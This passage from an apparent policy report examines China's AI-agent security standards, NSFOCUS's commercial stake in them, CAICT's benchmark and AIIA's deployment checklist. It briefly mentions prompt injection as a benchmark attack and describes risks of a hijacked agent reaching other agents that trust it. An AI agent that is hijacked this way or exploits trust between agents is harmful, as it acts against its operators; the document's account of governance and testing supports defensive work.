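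This is evidence against any claim that the guide has already benefited NSFOCUS commercially, but much weaker evidence against the claim about motive. A firm that hopes to sell into a market has most to gain from taking part in its standards before demand arrives, and the notice lists standards among the things that have yet to settle. Five months is also a short time for a guide to produce revenue, because customers have to find a budget, install the product and formally accept it. The notice cites slow projects and acceptance schedules as factors.

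The two statements also had different audiences. A company has reason to emphasize demand at a launch and to play it down in a notice meant to cool speculation in its shares. The company gave no percentage for "small" in the notice. For scale, 1% of its 2025 revenue would be about 25 million yuan, less than a twentieth of its research and development spending that year.

NSFOCUS's small size also limits what it could gain. 经济日报 cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that China's cybersecurity market will pass 80 billion yuan in 2026, more than 30 times the company's 2025 revenue. If the guide creates new demand, competitors will probably take most of it. A drafter gets a few months' notice and a credential to show customers, which is useful but far less than the power to write the market's rules in its own favor.

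NSFOCUS has relevant knowledge and a commercial interest in the guideline's controls. Without the drafting record, there is no way to tell whether that interest changed any clause.

### The mandatory standard on agent applications

The practice guide is likely to matter less once China has a binding standard on agents. The Standardization Administration approved a project to draft one in July 2026, as plan 20263116-Q-252, according to 宜. The project is meant to turn broad safety limits into requirements that testers can check, as a basis for supervision, market access and technical testing.

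If the standard covers only agents offered to the public, it would apply to their suppliers, whereas the guide is for whoever installs and runs an agent, including a bank that uses one only internally. NSFOCUS's customers in government, energy and finance will often use agents only internally too, so the guide may remain more relevant to them. Suppliers of public agents would have to meet the binding requirements before they could sell, which gives them a much stronger reason to pay for testing than a practice guide does.

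The two texts overlap. Much of the standard's spring draft, including its clauses on permissions and logging, was close to the controls that NSFOCUS promotes. The secretariat is adding practice guides on the same subject. On 29 July it released drafts on AI browsers and on interaction between agents for two weeks of comment, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines Addressing AI Browser Security* (2026). The interaction draft covers how agents deal with one another and with outside tools, and MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* notes that it echoes the mandatory project.

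宜's article gives most of the credit for the mandatory standard to China Mobile, which leads the drafting with CESI and CNCERT, and describes China Mobile's earlier work in several standards bodies at length. The article doesn't mention NSFOCUS, but a standard of this kind usually has many other drafting units, and the full list comes out with the finished text. NSFOCUS's part in the standard is unconfirmed. It could be contributing through WG9, if it is a member, or waiting for the public comment stage like any other firm.

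## CAICT, industry alliances and product tests

Companies can also shape AI security documents outside TC260. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry, whereas TC260's chair comes from the CAC. CAICT writes industry standards, tests products and helps lead the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). NSFOCUS says it has worked with CAICT on standards, but there is little public evidence that the two have worked together on AI security.

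### What CAICT does

According to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), the government uses the AIIA to bring local governments, universities and companies together, and sometimes to "pick winners" for subsidies. If it still chooses companies for subsidies this way, good standing in the alliance could bring a company money as well as influence.

CAICT drafted a set of voluntary AI safety commitments, which the AIIA released in December 2024. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed them, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organise safety teams and test their models by attacking them. CAICT describes outside checks on such disclosures as future work, so for now they are mostly self-reported.

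CAICT also runs tests, including the AI Safety Benchmark, which it started through the AIIA with more than 30 organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, including prompt injection. Its section for code-writing models has about 15,000 items in nine programming languages. The main national standard for generative AI sets exact figures for content but none for attacks, so CAICT is working on an area that TC260 left open.

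CAICT leads a project for an industry standard on how organisations manage the risks of AI systems. The industry ministry's own AI standards committee published a plan for safety governance standards in July 2025.

NSFOCUS isn't visibly involved in any of this work. CAICT's report acknowledges a dozen institutions, including Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, but no specialist security vendor. The acknowledgement ends in "and others", and the report doesn't name the 22 signatories or most of the benchmark's participants, so NSFOCUS could be among those left unnamed.

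### NSFOCUS's links with CAICT and the alliances

Only a few links have both a title and a date, and some of the dates are rough.

| Title | Body | Date | NSFOCUS's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of supply chain security capability | CAICT | By mid-2025 | Passed, in the first batch |
| Research report on software bills of materials | Not named | By mid-2025 | Helped to write it |
| "AI Pioneer Case" award | AIIA | By August 2026 | Won it for its AI security system |
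| AI Security Industry Map | Cloud Security Alliance, Greater China | September 2024 | Appears in five of 18 fields |

NSFOCUS's half-year report for 2025 mentions the certification and the research report, both of which concern ordinary software. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that its owner can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. The company planned to explore the same kind of work for language models.

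The award is the only specific link between NSFOCUS and the AIIA on AI security. The company mentions it, without a date, in a press release about something else (NSFOCUS, 2026). In the same sentence, the company claims recognition from an unnamed "national ministry". NSFOCUS's membership in the alliance is unconfirmed, and winning an award doesn't establish it.

NSFOCUS also lists 27 outside reports that featured its products in the first half of 2025. They come from research and consulting firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester, and none is from CAICT.

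NSFOCUS has a stronger position in cybersecurity alliances. It was the first chair of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, and it describes itself as the first corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance in the Asia-Pacific region. The Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China chapter has an AI security working group led by people from China Telecom and Ant Group, according to the chapter's page *AI安全工作组*. The page doesn't list the group's members, so NSFOCUS's participation is unconfirmed.

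The chapter put NSFOCUS on its map of the industry. NSFOCUS (2024) lists the five fields as threat detection and response, detection of malicious behaviour, AI in security operations, consulting, and the commercial use of new technology. Most of these involve using AI for defence rather than protecting AI systems. The chapter presents the map as a way for buyers to find products and for suppliers to promote them, so NSFOCUS's place on it isn't evidence that the company helped write anything.

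### The AIIA's guide to OpenClaw-type agents

In April 2026, the AIIA's safety governance committee published a guide to deploying OpenClaw and similar agents, after TC260's draft on the same subject but before TC260's final version. The guide's definition covers the original program, customised versions, and agents that companies build themselves on the same design.

AIIA sets out three principles. Operations should be trustworthy, so that the owner can verify and control what the agent does. Permissions should be controllable, which means granting as few as possible and reviewing them regularly. Risks should be traceable, with records that show who was responsible.

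Some of the risks it describes arise only with agents. An attacker who hijacks an agent with few permissions may be able to reach other agents that trust it. An agent can also get stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, running up a bill.

The guide ends with 52 checks, 22 for users and 30 for providers, meaning the companies that supply or host the agents.

| Stage | Users | Providers |
|---|---|---|
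| Deployment | 8 checks, including the risk of the intended use, where the agent will run, and its permissions | 16 checks, including the underlying model, access to networks and files, and whether high-risk tools are off by default |
| Use | 6 checks, including regular reviews of permissions, human approval of high-risk actions, and an emergency plan | 7 checks, including notice of updates, a way to undo them, and deadlines for fixing flaws |
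| Retirement | 8 checks, including export of data, cancelled passwords and keys, and key logs kept for at least six months | 7 checks, including ending all processes, deleting cloud resources, and giving auditors records |

Many of the checks are practical. After cancelling a key, for example, the user tries it to make sure the system rejects it. Other checks involve the industry ministry. A provider that finds a vulnerability should promptly report it to the ministry's database of flaws in AI products.

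The stages and the limits on permissions resemble those in TC260's guide. The main difference is in how an agent is retired. TC260 wants all the agent's data erased, while the AIIA wants users to export what they need and keep the logs. An organisation could probably follow both by storing the logs elsewhere before wiping the agent.

Four of the five demands that NSFOCUS drew from TC260's guide also appear in the AIIA's guide, which lacks only the inventory of agents. This weakens any suggestion that TC260 needed NSFOCUS to think of those four. The AIIA could have borrowed them from TC260's draft, which was already public, but its guide lists only three sources, all security warnings from mid-March, including one from the AIIA itself.

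The main organizations that wrote the guide are CAICT, Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, and the model developers Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. NSFOCUS is not among them. The guide also lists 31 experts without giving their employers, so someone from NSFOCUS may have contributed.

Most of the organizations that wrote the guide are companies it would call providers. To their credit, they set more checks for providers than for users. The guide also makes individual users directly responsible for the consequences of what they do with an agent, and companies that use agents responsible for the results and potential risks. A security vendor or a consumer group might have divided the responsibility differently.

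### The November 2026 pact

CAICT and 19 other organisations launched a self-discipline pact on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports. The newspaper names six of the 20: CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin. Whether NSFOCUS is one of the other 14 is unconfirmed.

The pact has eight measures, and much of it is about helping agents from different companies find one another and work together. On security, the signatories promise to assess risks in advance, monitor agents while they run, and stop them when they behave abnormally. They also promise to share information about risks and to try to use models, plug-ins and skills from reliable sources.

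These promises would create work for security vendors if companies took them seriously. But 科技日报 mentions no penalties or outside checks, and agents from different companies rarely work together yet. Ao Li, a vice president of CAICT, told the newspaper that connecting agents across platforms was still in technical trials.

### How tests help to sell products

To show a customer or regulator that it has dealt with the risks listed in a document, a company needs someone to turn the list into questions or attacks, run them and write up the results. NSFOCUS sells AI-SCAN for this work.

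The tool connects to a model through its API. The user enters the API's address and an access key, then picks one of four templates for testing content, according to NSFOCUS (2025). If a template follows an official list of risks, the company has something new to sell when that list changes.

Customers also want some assurance that the tool itself is good. In January 2026 the company announced that AI-SCAN had won recognition from an "authoritative institution". This was the research firm IDC, not CAICT or a government body. IDC had evaluated suppliers of platforms for testing language models in October 2025, on six points:

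- security of the model
- security of data
- security of content
- security of applications
- adaptation to particular industries
- unified management

NSFOCUS (2026) claims that it exceeded the requirements on all six. The announcement gives no scores and doesn't explain how IDC did the evaluation, so it is weak evidence of how well AI-SCAN finds faults. NSFOCUS also says the tool supports over 140 "evaluation standard frameworks". Six months earlier, the company gave the same figure for the number of language models the tool supports. The later wording is probably a mistake, but a buyer could take it to mean that AI-SCAN tests against 140 standards.

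Official tests carry more weight, as NSFOCUS recognises. Its *网络安全 2026*, a review of the previous year, discusses a test of AI for cybersecurity that the national emergency response centre announced in May 2025. The centre had invited participants privately in 2024, but this time it published an open call. It set seven tasks, including filtering security alerts, recognising attacks in network traffic and spotting abnormal credit card activity. Only one, detecting unsafe content generated by language models, was directly about AI safety.

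NSFOCUS predicts that the test will become an "arena" where AI model suppliers build their brands and a "shopping cart" for their customers. The company considers open tests more convincing than the official selection of model cases because they measure how well a product works. By that reasoning, its own "AI Pioneer Case" award counts for less than a good test result would. The review doesn't mention whether NSFOCUS entered the test.

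The centre also helps lead the drafting of the mandatory standard on agents. A vendor that does well in its tests therefore shows its technology to people who write the rules. That could make them more willing to listen to the vendor, though there is no evidence that it has done so for NSFOCUS.

In June 2026 CAICT and Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, issued a guide that brings tests and sales even closer together. It grades the security of AI assistants from L1 to L5. An assistant at L1 meets basic compliance requirements, while one at L5 can resist advanced, persistent attackers. Assessors review documents, check settings and try to break in. The guide describes security as an asset that sets a product apart from its competitors, according to 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026). A government office or bank could require a minimum grade in a tender, and suppliers would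 then have to pay for the work needed to reach it.

The same article shows how a drafter's interests can enter such a document. The guide stresses that assistants need an authoritative source of knowledge, and Xinhuanet (新华网), which helped write the guide, recommends the archive of its parent, the Xinhua news agency. The guide therefore creates demand for something Xinhuanet's parent can supply. The advice may still be sound, since reliable sources do reduce errors. Nothing public about NSFOCUS shows a drafter's interests as clearly.

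A test's commercial value also depends on whether buyers can compare results. CAICT acknowledges that they often can't, because the industry hasn't agreed on methods, data or measures, and small companies play little part in developing them. A vendor can choose the evaluation that suits its product and advertise the result, and customers can't easily tell whether a competitor passed a harder one.
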